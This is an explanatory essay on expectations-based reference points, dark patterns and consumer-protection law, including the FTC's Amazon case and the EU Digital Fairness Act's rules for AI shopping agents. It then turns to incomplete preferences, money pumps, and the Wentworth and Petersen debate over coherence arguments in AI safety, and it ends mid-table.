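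Differences between people may explain some of these failures. Suppose someone has a mug and can swap it for a pen, and each is worth $10 to her. If she tries to keep the mug, the experimenter will make her swap anyway with a probability of one half. A loss-averse person should swap at once, because when η is 1 and λ is 3, the expected disappointment from not knowing which item she will get is as bad as losing $10. But someone with a λ of 0.5, who enjoys gains more than she minds losses, should try to keep the mug, because the uncertainty gives her pleasure worth $2.50. If a study includes both kinds of people, their responses can cancel out.

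Goette, Harms and Sprenger used forced swaps of this kind in *Randomizing Endowments*, and people on average did not respond as the theory predicts. In *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses first. They argue that earlier tests wrongly assumed everyone is loss averse, and that the theory predicts responses better once researchers allow for people who are not.

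This makes estimates of loss aversion important for testing the theory. Brown and colleagues' average of about two is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10, but it describes the average study, not each participant. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed raw data from a smaller set of gambling experiments and estimated only 1.31. An average that low would be consistent with many people being barely loss averse or not loss averse at all. Neither figure shows where people's reference points come from, since most of these experiments take the reference point as given.

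### Surprises that workers notice

A worker can be disappointed with her pay only if she notices that it is lower than she expected. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) asked 1,632 people on Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, how much they would like to earn in five minutes. They then offered these people work clicking on emojis, either at that rate or at a rate 5 to 20 percent higher or lower. Each task took longer than the last for the same pay, and workers decided when to stop. Pay 10 percent below expectations reduced the time they worked by about 15 percent, while pay 10 percent above expectations raised it by only about 7.5 percent.

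These workers did less when pay was disappointing because low pay per task makes each further task less rewarding. The driver who falls short of a daily target responds differently because the shortfall makes the next dollar more valuable.

Workers in the emoji experiment could see their pay on screen throughout. In an ordinary week on the platform, the same people responded much less to surprises in their pay, and no more strongly to bad ones than to good ones. But those who could accurately recall what they had earned responded almost as strongly as in the experiment. They may differ from other workers in other ways, but the pattern suggests that many people fail to react to lower pay because they haven't noticed it. If so, an employer or platform would do best to publicise pay rises and make cuts hard to see.

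Professional ski jumping offers a test with experts and real prizes. The best 30 of 50 jumpers in the first round go on to the second. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025), in *Varying reference-point salience*, compared jumpers who had ranked just inside the top 30 in qualifying with those just outside. Before 2017, the ten best athletes skipped qualifying, so the jumper who was effectively 30th appeared as 20th in the results. In those years, the two groups performed no differently. After a rule change made the 30th jumper appear as 30th, those just inside the top 30 did better than those just outside.

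### Goals and prepaid bonuses

An employer can raise workers' expectations by offering more money, but then it has to pay that money. In Abeler and colleagues' experiment, the higher fixed payment led to about ten more tables per student and raised the average payout by about €3. That is about 30 cents per extra table, which is more than the piece rate of 20 cents.

Showing workers an earnings goal can be cheaper for a firm, because they close the gap to the goal with their own earnings. In 2017 the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber described messages that Uber showed drivers who tried to log off, including one to a driver who was $10 short of earning $330.

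Suppose a driver makes $20 an hour and, at the end of a long day, would rather go home than drive for less than $25 an hour. She is about to log off when she sees a message that she is $10 short of a round number. If dollars below that goal count double for her, the $10 she can make in the next half hour feels like $20, and she keeps driving. By the value she put on her time before the message, she has given up $12.50 worth of rest for $10, while the company earns commission on the extra fares. This exploits her, though only by a small amount on any one day. The company has to choose the goal carefully, because a driver who reaches it early may go home sooner than she otherwise would.

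Another method is to pay a bonus in advance and take it back from workers who miss the target. Suppose extra effort raises a worker's chance of earning a $100 bonus by 20 percentage points. That is worth $20 to her if she thinks of the bonus as a gain, and $40 if she thinks of it as hers to lose and counts losses double. By paying in advance, an employer could get effort that costs her $30, which would leave her $10 worse off if the bonus is valued as a gain.

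Tanjim Hossain and John List tested the idea in a Chinese electronics factory in 2012. Bonuses raised productivity whether they were described as gains or losses, but the loss description raised the productivity of teams by about another 1 percent. The same year, Roland Fryer, Steven Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff reported a larger effect among teachers near Chicago. When teachers received the bonus at the start of the year and had to return it if their students did badly, maths scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. A bonus at the end of the year had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

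These results have not held up well. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Paul Ferraro and Dustan Tracy found that presenting pay as a possible loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.02 in the field, and they suspected that researchers had left weak laboratory results unpublished. In their own experiment, most workers preferred the ordinary bonus. Lamar Pierce, Alex Rees-Jones and Charlotte Blank randomly varied the timing of sales bonuses at 294 car dealerships and estimated that paying them in advance reduced sales by 5 percent. They attribute this partly to dealers gaming the targets. An employer who prepaid bonuses because of the early studies could easily lose money.

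### All-or-nothing bonuses

In 2010, Fabian Herweg, Daniel Müller and Philipp Weinschenk used the expectations theory to explain why so many firms pay a single bonus for meeting a target instead of rewarding every improvement. A single bonus creates only two possible pay levels, so a worker can be disappointed only by missing it, whereas more pay levels would create more ways to be disappointed.

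Suppose a salesperson's results can be poor, fair or good. If she works hard, the chances are 25, 50 and 25 percent, and if she doesn't, they are 50, 40 and 10 percent. A graduated scheme pays $0, $60 or $120. An all-or-nothing scheme pays $80 for fair or good results. Both cost the firm $60 on average if she works hard.

| | Graduated bonus | All-or-nothing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay she can expect from working hard | $24 | $20 |
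| What working hard is worth to her, including disappointment (η = 1, λ = 3) | $19.80 | $30 |

A worker who isn't loss averse would work harder under the graduated scheme, but a loss-averse worker works harder under the all-or-nothing scheme, because effort makes the single bonus more certain as well as more likely. She is also better off under it, since she can expect less disappointment for the same average pay.

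This works only if she has a good chance of getting the bonus. If she is unlikely to get it, working harder raises her hopes and so her expected disappointment. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, prove a similar result for employees who compete for bonuses. Loss aversion lowers effort if at most half of them win anything, and raises it if at least half win the same top prize. A firm with loss-averse staff should therefore avoid giving one large prize to its best performer.

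### Expectations that an employer fails to meet

Workers can punish an employer for a disappointing pay decision. In 2006 Alexandre Mas studied police in New Jersey, where an arbitrator settled pay disputes by choosing either the union's final offer or the employer's. Police cleared about 12 percent more crimes in the months after the union won than after it lost, so a town that won paid less but also got less policing. After a loss, performance fell more the further the award was below the union's demand. The officers may have been resentful as well as disappointed, since a rejected demand can seem unfair even to someone who expected the rejection.

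Adamo and Cantarella estimate that people work about 4 percent more if a firm announces a 5 percent pay rise and delivers it. If the firm announces 10 percent and delivers 5, the higher expectation and the disappointment nearly cancel out, and people work only about 1 percent more. The firm pays the same per task in both cases. The estimates come from people clicking on emojis for a few minutes, so they leave out the anger and resignations that could follow a broken promise in a long-term job.

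People may also leave for good. Backus, Blake and Masterov (2017), in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, studied online auction bidders who were suddenly outbid. A bidder's chance of leaving the marketplace rose by 6 percentage points for each extra day they had been in the lead. The increase was smaller for more experienced bidders. By analogy, an employer that raises hopes it can't meet may lose its newest workers first.

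### How firmly expectations are established

The evidence shows that expectations can act as a reference point, but not that they usually do or that they replace the status quo. The results from Abeler and colleagues' control group and the reversal that Crawford and Meng found are hard to explain without expectations. But some of the best-controlled exchange experiments found no effect of expectations, and in the complete taxi records, earnings surprises play only a small role.

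Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Thakral and Tô's drivers adjusted almost fully within four hours, while Adamo and Cantarella's workers kept comparing their pay with the rate they had first named, even after working at other rates. Heffetz has proposed that a new expectation has to sink in before it becomes a reference point. A probability read on a laboratory screen a few minutes ago may not have sunk in, but a salary someone has counted on for months probably has.

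If this is right, employers can use expectations more than shops can, because a worker has a long time to get used to a promised raise. The models of random sales depend on a customer becoming attached to shoes she has only a chance of buying, and the failed exchange experiments cast the most doubt on that step. A better test would first measure each person's loss aversion, then give people different chances of receiving a product and vary whether they wait ten minutes or a week before naming a price for it.

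## Dark patterns, sludge and their regulation, from 2010

An expectation may take hours or days to become a reference point, and a website often has a customer's attention for only a few seconds, but its designer has other ways to influence choices. In 2010 Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. He now prefers "deceptive pattern", although many of these designs work without deceiving anyone.

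### Reference points, effort and deception

| Design | Example | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected box | Travel insurance already ticked at the checkout | Inattention, and sometimes the reference point |
| Loss-worded refusal | A button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping" | The reference point |
| Obstructed cancellation | Joining takes two clicks and leaving takes a phone call | Effort |
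| Repeated prompts | An app that asks for the same permission every week | Effort |
| False scarcity | "Only 2 left" when the warehouse is full | Deception |

A preselected box for insurance moves a customer's reference point only if she notices the insurance, comes to think of it as part of the purchase and feels a loss when she unticks the box. If she never sees the box, she pays for the insurance even though her reference point has not moved.

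Wording a refusal button as a loss shifts the customer's reference point more directly. Suppose a shopper values free delivery at $10 a month and a membership costs $15. She declines if she sees free delivery as a gain. But if the button makes her feel she is giving it up, and she counts losses double, refusing feels like losing $20, so she joins. Designers call this "confirmshaming" because many such buttons also try to embarrass the customer.

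Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" in 2018 for needless effort placed in the way of a choice. It works even on fully rational customers, and small obstacles add up. If one in ten of the remaining customers gives up at each of six cancellation screens, 47 percent never finish cancelling.

Repeated prompts exploit the fact that the app stops asking after a yes but not after a no. If each user has a 5 percent chance of agreeing each time, 64 percent of users will have agreed by the twentieth prompt.

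A true low-stock message is useful to customers, but a seller who posts a false one is lying about what will happen if they wait. The false message may also make customers worry about missing out, which they would stop doing if they knew how much stock there was.

### How often shops use them

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or 11.1 percent. These included 632 low-stock messages, 393 countdown timers, 169 cases of confirmshaming and only 31 cases of subscriptions that were hard to cancel.

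The program read the text on product, basket and checkout pages but did not try to cancel anything, so it probably missed most cases of obstruction. Some of the low-stock messages it found, however, may have been true. The researchers confirmed outright deception on 183 sites.

### Experiments on sign-ups

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, gave about 2,000 Americans a survey on privacy that ended with an offer of identity-theft protection for a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged anyone.

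People in the control group could accept or decline straight away. In the mild version, the choices were to accept, which the page recommended, or to see "other options". Those who looked further had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, which people had to wait through, and then a confusingly worded final question. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results:

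| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, among people who finished | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |

If 11 percent is the share who really wanted the plan, about three-quarters of the people who accepted it in the aggressive version did not want it. But more than a tenth of the people shown that version quit the survey, and only the aggressive version made people angry. The mild version still more than doubled sign-ups, so a company that hopes to keep its customers might earn more from it. Less educated people were especially susceptible to the mild version.

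Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made little difference. A tripled price should have mattered to people who understood what they were buying, so many buyers probably didn't understand.

A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Confirmshaming, a form of loaded wording, had a moderate effect, and messages urging people to act now had none. In this setting, deception and added effort had more effect than shifting the reference point.

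Shops, by contrast, mostly use low-stock messages and timers. They may know that these work for products that can sell out, such as shoes, an effect the experiment would have missed because it tested an identity-theft plan, which can't. They may also be copying each other, since a timer is easy to add and few shops measure its effect properly.

In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested whether customers who care enough will protect themselves, as sceptics of regulation say. They told people to choose the most private settings available on a video-streaming site. Obstruction, preselection and confusing wording still led many to give up information, and repeated prompts had a separate effect.

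### Cookie banners

Researchers can test these designs during people's ordinary browsing by varying cookie banners, which ask visitors for permission to track them. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that randomly varied the banners they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance the most, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

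Most people don't care much about cookies, so these results provide little evidence about loss aversion, but they show how much a single click can deter people. The same click would probably stop fewer people from cancelling a $15 monthly charge, because they have more to gain by cancelling.

### What the law treats as the wrong

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns partly by whether their designers act knowingly. A regulator would find this hard to prove, because a firm can test fifty versions of a page and keep the one that sells most without anyone there knowing why it sells.

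American law regulates these practices mainly by their effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer, or that cause substantial harm which customers can't reasonably avoid and which benefits don't outweigh. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 also requires sellers of online subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

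These tests work well for lies and obstruction, but defaults are harder to judge. A pension that enrols staff automatically and a pre-ticked box for unwanted insurance both rely on people doing nothing. One approach is to look at what people pick when they have to choose. By that standard, the identity-theft plan would be a bad default, since only 11 percent of the control group wanted it.

But a default that most people want can still do more harm than good. Suppose a subscription has 1,000 customers, of whom 800 want to continue and 200 don't. If it renews automatically and each of the 200 pays $60 before cancelling, they lose $12,000 in all. If it ends automatically and a quarter of the 800 forget to renew, each losing $30 worth of service, the total loss is $6,000. If half of the 800 forget, the two defaults are equally costly. A regulator would therefore need to know how forgetful each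 group is, as well as its size. It can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the default alone and requiring a reminder and an easy way to cancel, which help the 200 without interrupting anyone else's service.

### The case against Amazon

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their informed consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC objected to the "No, I don't want Free Shipping" button and to a cancellation process that Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC said in its complaint that the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Business Insider had reported in 2022 that Prime cancellations fell by 14 percent at one point after Amazon introduced the process.

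The law firm Katten comments that no single screen in the complaint looks like a problem on its own. Any rule that judges designs one at a time could therefore miss cases where a company obstructs users with a series of individually harmless screens.

In September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting billing details before disclosing all the terms. MediaPost's *Amazon Settles 'Dark Patterns' Charges For $2.5 Billion* reports that the company settled a week later, two days into the trial, without admitting or denying the allegations. Amazon said it had always followed the law.

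Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Fortune (2025) reports that about 35 million customers were affected, with refunds of up to $51 each, or less than three and a half months of Prime fees. Amazon took in about $44 billion from subscriptions of all kinds in 2024, so the settlement came to roughly three weeks of that revenue. The court order may matter more than the money, because it requires a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process as easy as signing up.

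### The American cancellation rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling any automatically renewing subscription as easy as starting it. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect.

The court vacated the click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds, without deciding whether easy cancellation was a good idea. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The FTC had estimated that the rule's effect would fall below the $100 million a year that triggers this requirement. An administrative judge disagreed, reasoning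 that costs would pass that figure if each affected business needed even 23 hours of professional help.

Some businesses also objected to an early draft that restricted the discounts and other offers they could make to customers who were cancelling. They had a point, because some customers are glad to stay at a lower price, and an offer they can dismiss in one click needn't be sludge. The FTC dropped the restriction.

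The decision brought back a rule from 1973. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) says it covers product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships goods and bills for them unless the subscriber refuses in time. In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking for public comments. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* calls this the start of a process that will take years. Meanwhile, the FTC brings individual cases under the 2010 law, including one in 2025 over Uber's subscription. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts roughly 30 states that have acted themselves.

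### European and British rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or distort their decisions. The ban applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't cover an ordinary online shop selling its own goods. It also excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law covers.

The *Digital Fairness Act*, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine firms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

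Besides the general ban, the proposal lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, also lists false impressions of scarcity and pages that present a refusal as the wrong choice. A list means regulators don't have to prove harm each time, but designers can work around it. The Commission could therefore add designs without new legislation, and a separate article would ban attempts to get round the rules.

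The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off addictive features, such as endless scrolling, by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a digital rights advocate, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it chose to require an off switch instead, partly because it was worried about disrupting businesses. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, when companies made it hard for people to use their right to refuse. The evidence on defaults supports this worry, since many people who would have left the feature off will never find the switch.

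*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that the Act is unnecessary because existing law already deals with these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but replies that the practices have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case. The Commission estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes lost time, so it depends heavily on how consumers' time is valued.

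Britain passed its subscription rules in 2024 but has not yet brought them into force. Businesses will have to give clear information before the sale, send reminders before a subscription renews and offer a simple way to cancel. The government estimated that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want. It has postponed the rules more than once, and Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* gives the expected start date as spring 2027. A separate part of the same law, which bans unfair commercial practices, has applied since April 2025 and can already cover dark patterns.

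### Whether rules change what firms do

Bans on dark patterns achieve little if firms don't expect anyone to enforce them. In 2023, the European Commission and national authorities reported that 148 of the 399 online shops they had checked used at least one of three kinds of dark pattern. Forty-two had false countdown timers, which EU law had banned outright for more than a decade. Germany has required a cancellation button on websites since July 2022, but consumer groups found many companies without a proper one.

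Large fines for a specific fault have had clearer results. In January 2022 the French privacy regulator announced a €150 million fine against Google because users could accept cookies in one click but needed several to refuse them. Google added a "reject all" button across Europe that year. The regulator could both measure the fault and check the remedy by counting clicks.

Checking websites doesn't show whether customers benefit. If most subscribers forget their subscriptions, easier cancellation will help only the few who remember to cancel. A better test would compare American states that adopted a cancellation law with states that didn't, measuring how many people cancel and how long after they last used the service. Regulators could also order firms to try a shorter cancellation process on a random half of their customers and report the difference.

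### When an AI agent does the shopping

Most of these rules assume that a person is looking at the screen. In 2025 the legal scholar Christoph Busch warned that a Digital Fairness Act based on this assumption would be out of date on arrival (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). The Commission's proposal addresses this with rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf.

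When first using an AI agent, the customer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none at all. The provider could not rely on a default. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) singles out the rule on conflicts of interest. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and wait for confirmation, even if the customer had chosen full autonomy. With full autonomy, an agent funded by subscriptions rather than commissions could buy without asking.

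British law may apply to the provider too. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of an agent that shows a false countdown while asking its user to authorise a purchase.

These rules govern what an agent's provider does to its own customer. It is less clear whether the law covers a shop's page that misleads the agent. The proposed general ban would protect consumers from interfaces that deceive them or distort their economic behaviour. If a page misleads only the software, the customer can still end up with a contract she didn't want, but she never saw the page, so a court could reasonably read the ban either way. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

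## Agents that keep the status quo when they cannot rank their options, from 1986

Laws on dark patterns limit what a seller may show a shopper. A shopper, whether a person or a program, can also protect itself with a simple rule: keep what it has unless it strictly prefers the offer. Economists have studied this status quo rule since 1986 as a sensible policy for agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Such an agent has looked at the offer and found no reason to accept it, unlike a customer who never gets round to switching.

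### Unranked options and equal options

A traveller may be unable to say whether she prefers a comfortable hotel far from the centre or a shabby one close to it. If she thinks they are equally good, a small improvement to the comfortable hotel, such as free breakfast, should make her prefer it. If she still can't say which she prefers, she had not ranked the two hotels, even as equals.

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* applied this idea to uncertainty in 1986. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley dropped the usual assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options, and added the status quo rule as an "inertia assumption". In this theory an agent can hold a range of probabilities, and it prefers one option to another only if that option is better at every probability in the range.

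For example, an agent might think the chance of rain is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. If a ticket pays $100 when it rains, an agent that doesn't mind risk will buy it for less than $40 and sell it for more than $60. At $50 it does neither. An owner who won't sell at $50 and a non-owner who won't buy at $50 may therefore have the same tastes and beliefs.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, uses incomplete preferences to reinterpret the evidence that people tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually assume that a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler objects that this treats a person as a different agent whenever their possessions change, which makes it impossible to judge whether a trade left them better or worse off. If their preferences are incomplete but stay the same, we can make that judgment whenever they can rank the two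 outcomes. Keeping the status quo can then serve the person's interests, and they have no reason to stop.

Mandler argues in a later book, *Economics without Preferences*, that people who choose arbitrarily between options they can't rank endanger goals they are sure about, such as becoming richer. Sticking to the status quo removes that danger. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several other supposed errors, including valuations that depend on an arbitrary first price but stay consistent afterwards.

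*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) derives two models from observable choices. Both allow for status quo bias and include ordinary rational choice as a special case. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes a two-step procedure in which the agent first rules out every option that doesn't appeal to it compared with what it has, then picks the best of the rest as a classical agent would. If the agent is attached strongly enough to the status quo, the first step amounts to requiring that an option be better than the status quo on several criteria at once.

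In the 2013 model, the status quo can rule options out but can't change how the agent ranks those that remain. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that this may be unrealistic, since someone who works in New York might prefer an offer from Boston to one from San Diego because of their current job. In the laboratory experiment by Dean and colleagues, starting with a risky lottery led some people to choose an even riskier one, which supports that doubt.

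### A money pump and how the rule stops it

A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose the traveller scores hotels on comfort and location, and prefers one hotel to another only if it scores higher on both. She has a room in a hotel that scores 2 for comfort and 5 for location, and is willing to swap between hotels that she can't rank.

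A booking site offers her a room in a (5,2) hotel, which is more comfortable but further out, and she accepts. It then offers her a (1,4) hotel, which is less comfortable but closer, and she accepts again. This hotel is worse on both scores than the one she started with, so when the site offers to move her back to her original hotel for $10, she pays. After ten rounds, she has the same room she started with and has lost $100.

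The site could not do this if she thought the (2,5) and (5,2) hotels were equally good. She prefers (2,5) to (1,4), so she would then also prefer (5,2) to (1,4) and would refuse the second swap. The pump works because she swaps unranked hotels as if they were equal, although her preferences don't rank them as equal.

Under the status quo rule, she refuses the first swap because the (5,2) hotel has a worse location. Every trade she accepts raises both scores, so no series of trades can return her to her original hotel or leave her with a worse one.

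### How the order of offers decides the result

The rule still lets the site choose which hotel she ends up with. Suppose she starts with a poor hotel that scores (1,1), and the site can offer three others.

| Order of offers | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Final hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,5), (5,2), (6,3) | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | (2,5) |
| (5,2), (6,3), (2,5) | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | (6,3) |

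The traveller and the hotels are the same in both rows. If the (6,3) hotel pays the site a $40 commission and the (2,5) hotel pays $10, the site earns an extra $30 by using the second order. She doesn't rank either final hotel above the other, so this is not exploitation as defined at the start.

None of the hotels the site offered her is better on both scores than the one she keeps, so none is better by her own ranking. When she refuses a hotel, at least one of its scores is no higher than the same score for the hotel she has. The scores of the hotel she holds never fall afterwards, so the refused hotel can't be higher on both scores than her final one. Every hotel she accepted and later gave up was worse than its replacement.

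The same proof works for any agent whose preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If the agent preferred an option x that it had refused to its final holding, it would also have preferred x to what it had at the time, and would have accepted. The agent doesn't need to know what offers are coming or remember past ones. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study a related requirement, that a choice should be no worse than some reference option, and suggest that an agent making several choices in a row use the previous one as the reference.

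The site can lead the traveller to any hotel she prefers to her present one, provided it doesn't offer a better one afterwards. That includes all three hotels if she starts at (1,1), but none if she starts at (2,5). The site therefore has most influence over customers who start with little, and over those whose starting point it can set, for instance by preselecting a hotel.

The site has more influence when the traveller compares hotels on more criteria. If scores are random and independent, she can't rank about half of all pairs of hotels on two criteria, and about 94 percent on five. She is then more likely to keep whatever she accepts first.

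A customer with no booking yet may respond differently. In Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (2015), an agent without a specific status quo chooses an option only if it is better than another option on the list and no option on the list is better than it. If no option qualifies, the agent puts off choosing. The traveller would book neither hotel if offered only (2,5) and (5,2). But if the site adds a (4,1) hotel, she has a reason to pick (5,2), which is better than the new one on both scores. Adding a (1,4) hotel instead would lead her to pick (2,5). In the experiments Gerasimou reviews, between 20 and 45 percent of people put off choosing, though most of the choices were hypothetical.

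The traveller could reduce the site's influence by asking for the full list before accepting anything, then picking at random from the hotels that no other hotel beats on both scores. With the three hotels in the table, she would get (6,3) half the time, whatever the order. The site would still choose which hotels to list.

### Missed improvements and forced swaps

The status quo rule can also make an agent miss an improvement. Suppose the traveller has the (2,5) hotel and would prefer one that scores (3,6), but the site offers that hotel only to guests who have first moved to (5,2). She refuses to move to (5,2), and even if she were already there, she would refuse the (3,6) hotel because it is less comfortable. The rule rejects each swap, although the two together would raise both her scores.

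This doesn't contradict the proof, because the site never offered her a direct swap from (2,5) to (3,6). A seller that wants to save its best rooms for other customers can use this rule by placing an unranked option in the way. If the seller gains by doing so, it exploits her, because she ends up with a hotel she ranks below one she could have had.

The protection fails if someone else can change what the agent has. Suppose the site's terms allow it to move guests to another hotel unless they strictly prefer the one they have. It can move the traveller from (2,5) to (5,2) because she can't rank the two. It can then move her to (1,4) because the location is better, so she doesn't strictly prefer (5,2). She is now worse off on both scores than when she started, although she never agreed to a swap.

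These are the same moves as in the money pump. The status quo rule prevents them only if the agent's status quo cannot change without its active agreement. A weaker safeguard would be to let her compare each new hotel with her original booking, so that she could object to (1,4).

### Wentworth's committee and the contract that undid it

AI safety researchers became interested in incomplete preferences because of coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent will waste resources or let others exploit it unless it acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number. If this is right, an advanced AI system would probably come to maximise a utility function, whatever preferences it started with.

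John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argued that incomplete preferences are an exception. An agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, loses nothing in trades. Wentworth showed that, with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences, such an agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. The traveller, for example, acts like a committee with one member who cares about comfort and another who cares about location. The argument covered only choices whose outcomes are known for sure.

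Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's, in the same order, are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni.

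Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. They have four possible policies.

| Policy | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

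If John and David sign a contract to accept both swaps, each gains 0.5 on average compared with vetoing them. They still end up with anchovy half the time, though on different occasions, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. If pepperoni were offered twice as often as anchovy, they could draw lots in advance so that David gave up his veto only half the time.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, it can gain by committing to more complete preferences. They infer that such agents will tend to become utility maximisers. Their argument depends on John and David agreeing about how often each offer will come. A counterparty that knows the contract could profit at David's expense by offering far more pepperoni than the two expected.

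They also point out that John and David are inconsistent, because the two ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can happen when a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, objected that the loss comes from this short-sighted veto rule, not from incomplete preferences. An agent that can't rank mushroom against anchovy is free to swap mushroom for anchovy without a contract, and has good reason to if it expects to swap the anchovy for pepperoni later. Similarly, a traveller who knew about the route to the (3,6) hotel could accept (5,2) on the way there.

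### Petersen's rule for agents that plan ahead

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this reply into a theorem. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent must discard any available plan that is worse than another available plan. Among those that remain, it must avoid any that was worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier, but it may pick freely from the rest.

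Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule never chooses a plan when it could have had a strictly better one, even if it is uncertain about what will happen. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences do not form a cycle and that it knows which offers may come and how likely they are. If the agent picks its favourite plan again at each step, the proof also assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its possible final choices does not need this last condition.

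A traveller who foresees the route from (2,5) through (5,2) to (3,6) won't stay at (2,5), because (3,6) is better on both scores. She may still stop at (5,2), which she can't rank against either of the others. She won't follow the money pump to (1,4), because she could have kept (2,5), which is better on both scores.

Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. Suppose she moves to (5,2), expecting no further offers, and the site then offers (1,4). Under Petersen's extension of the rule, she refuses because she remembers that she could have had something better. The extension can't help her if she stays at (2,5) and only later learns that (5,2) would have led to (3,6). An agent with complete preferences can suffer from the same ignorance.

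| | Status quo rule | Petersen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The final holding is no worse than the starting one or any direct offer | The agent never picks a plan that is worse than another available one |
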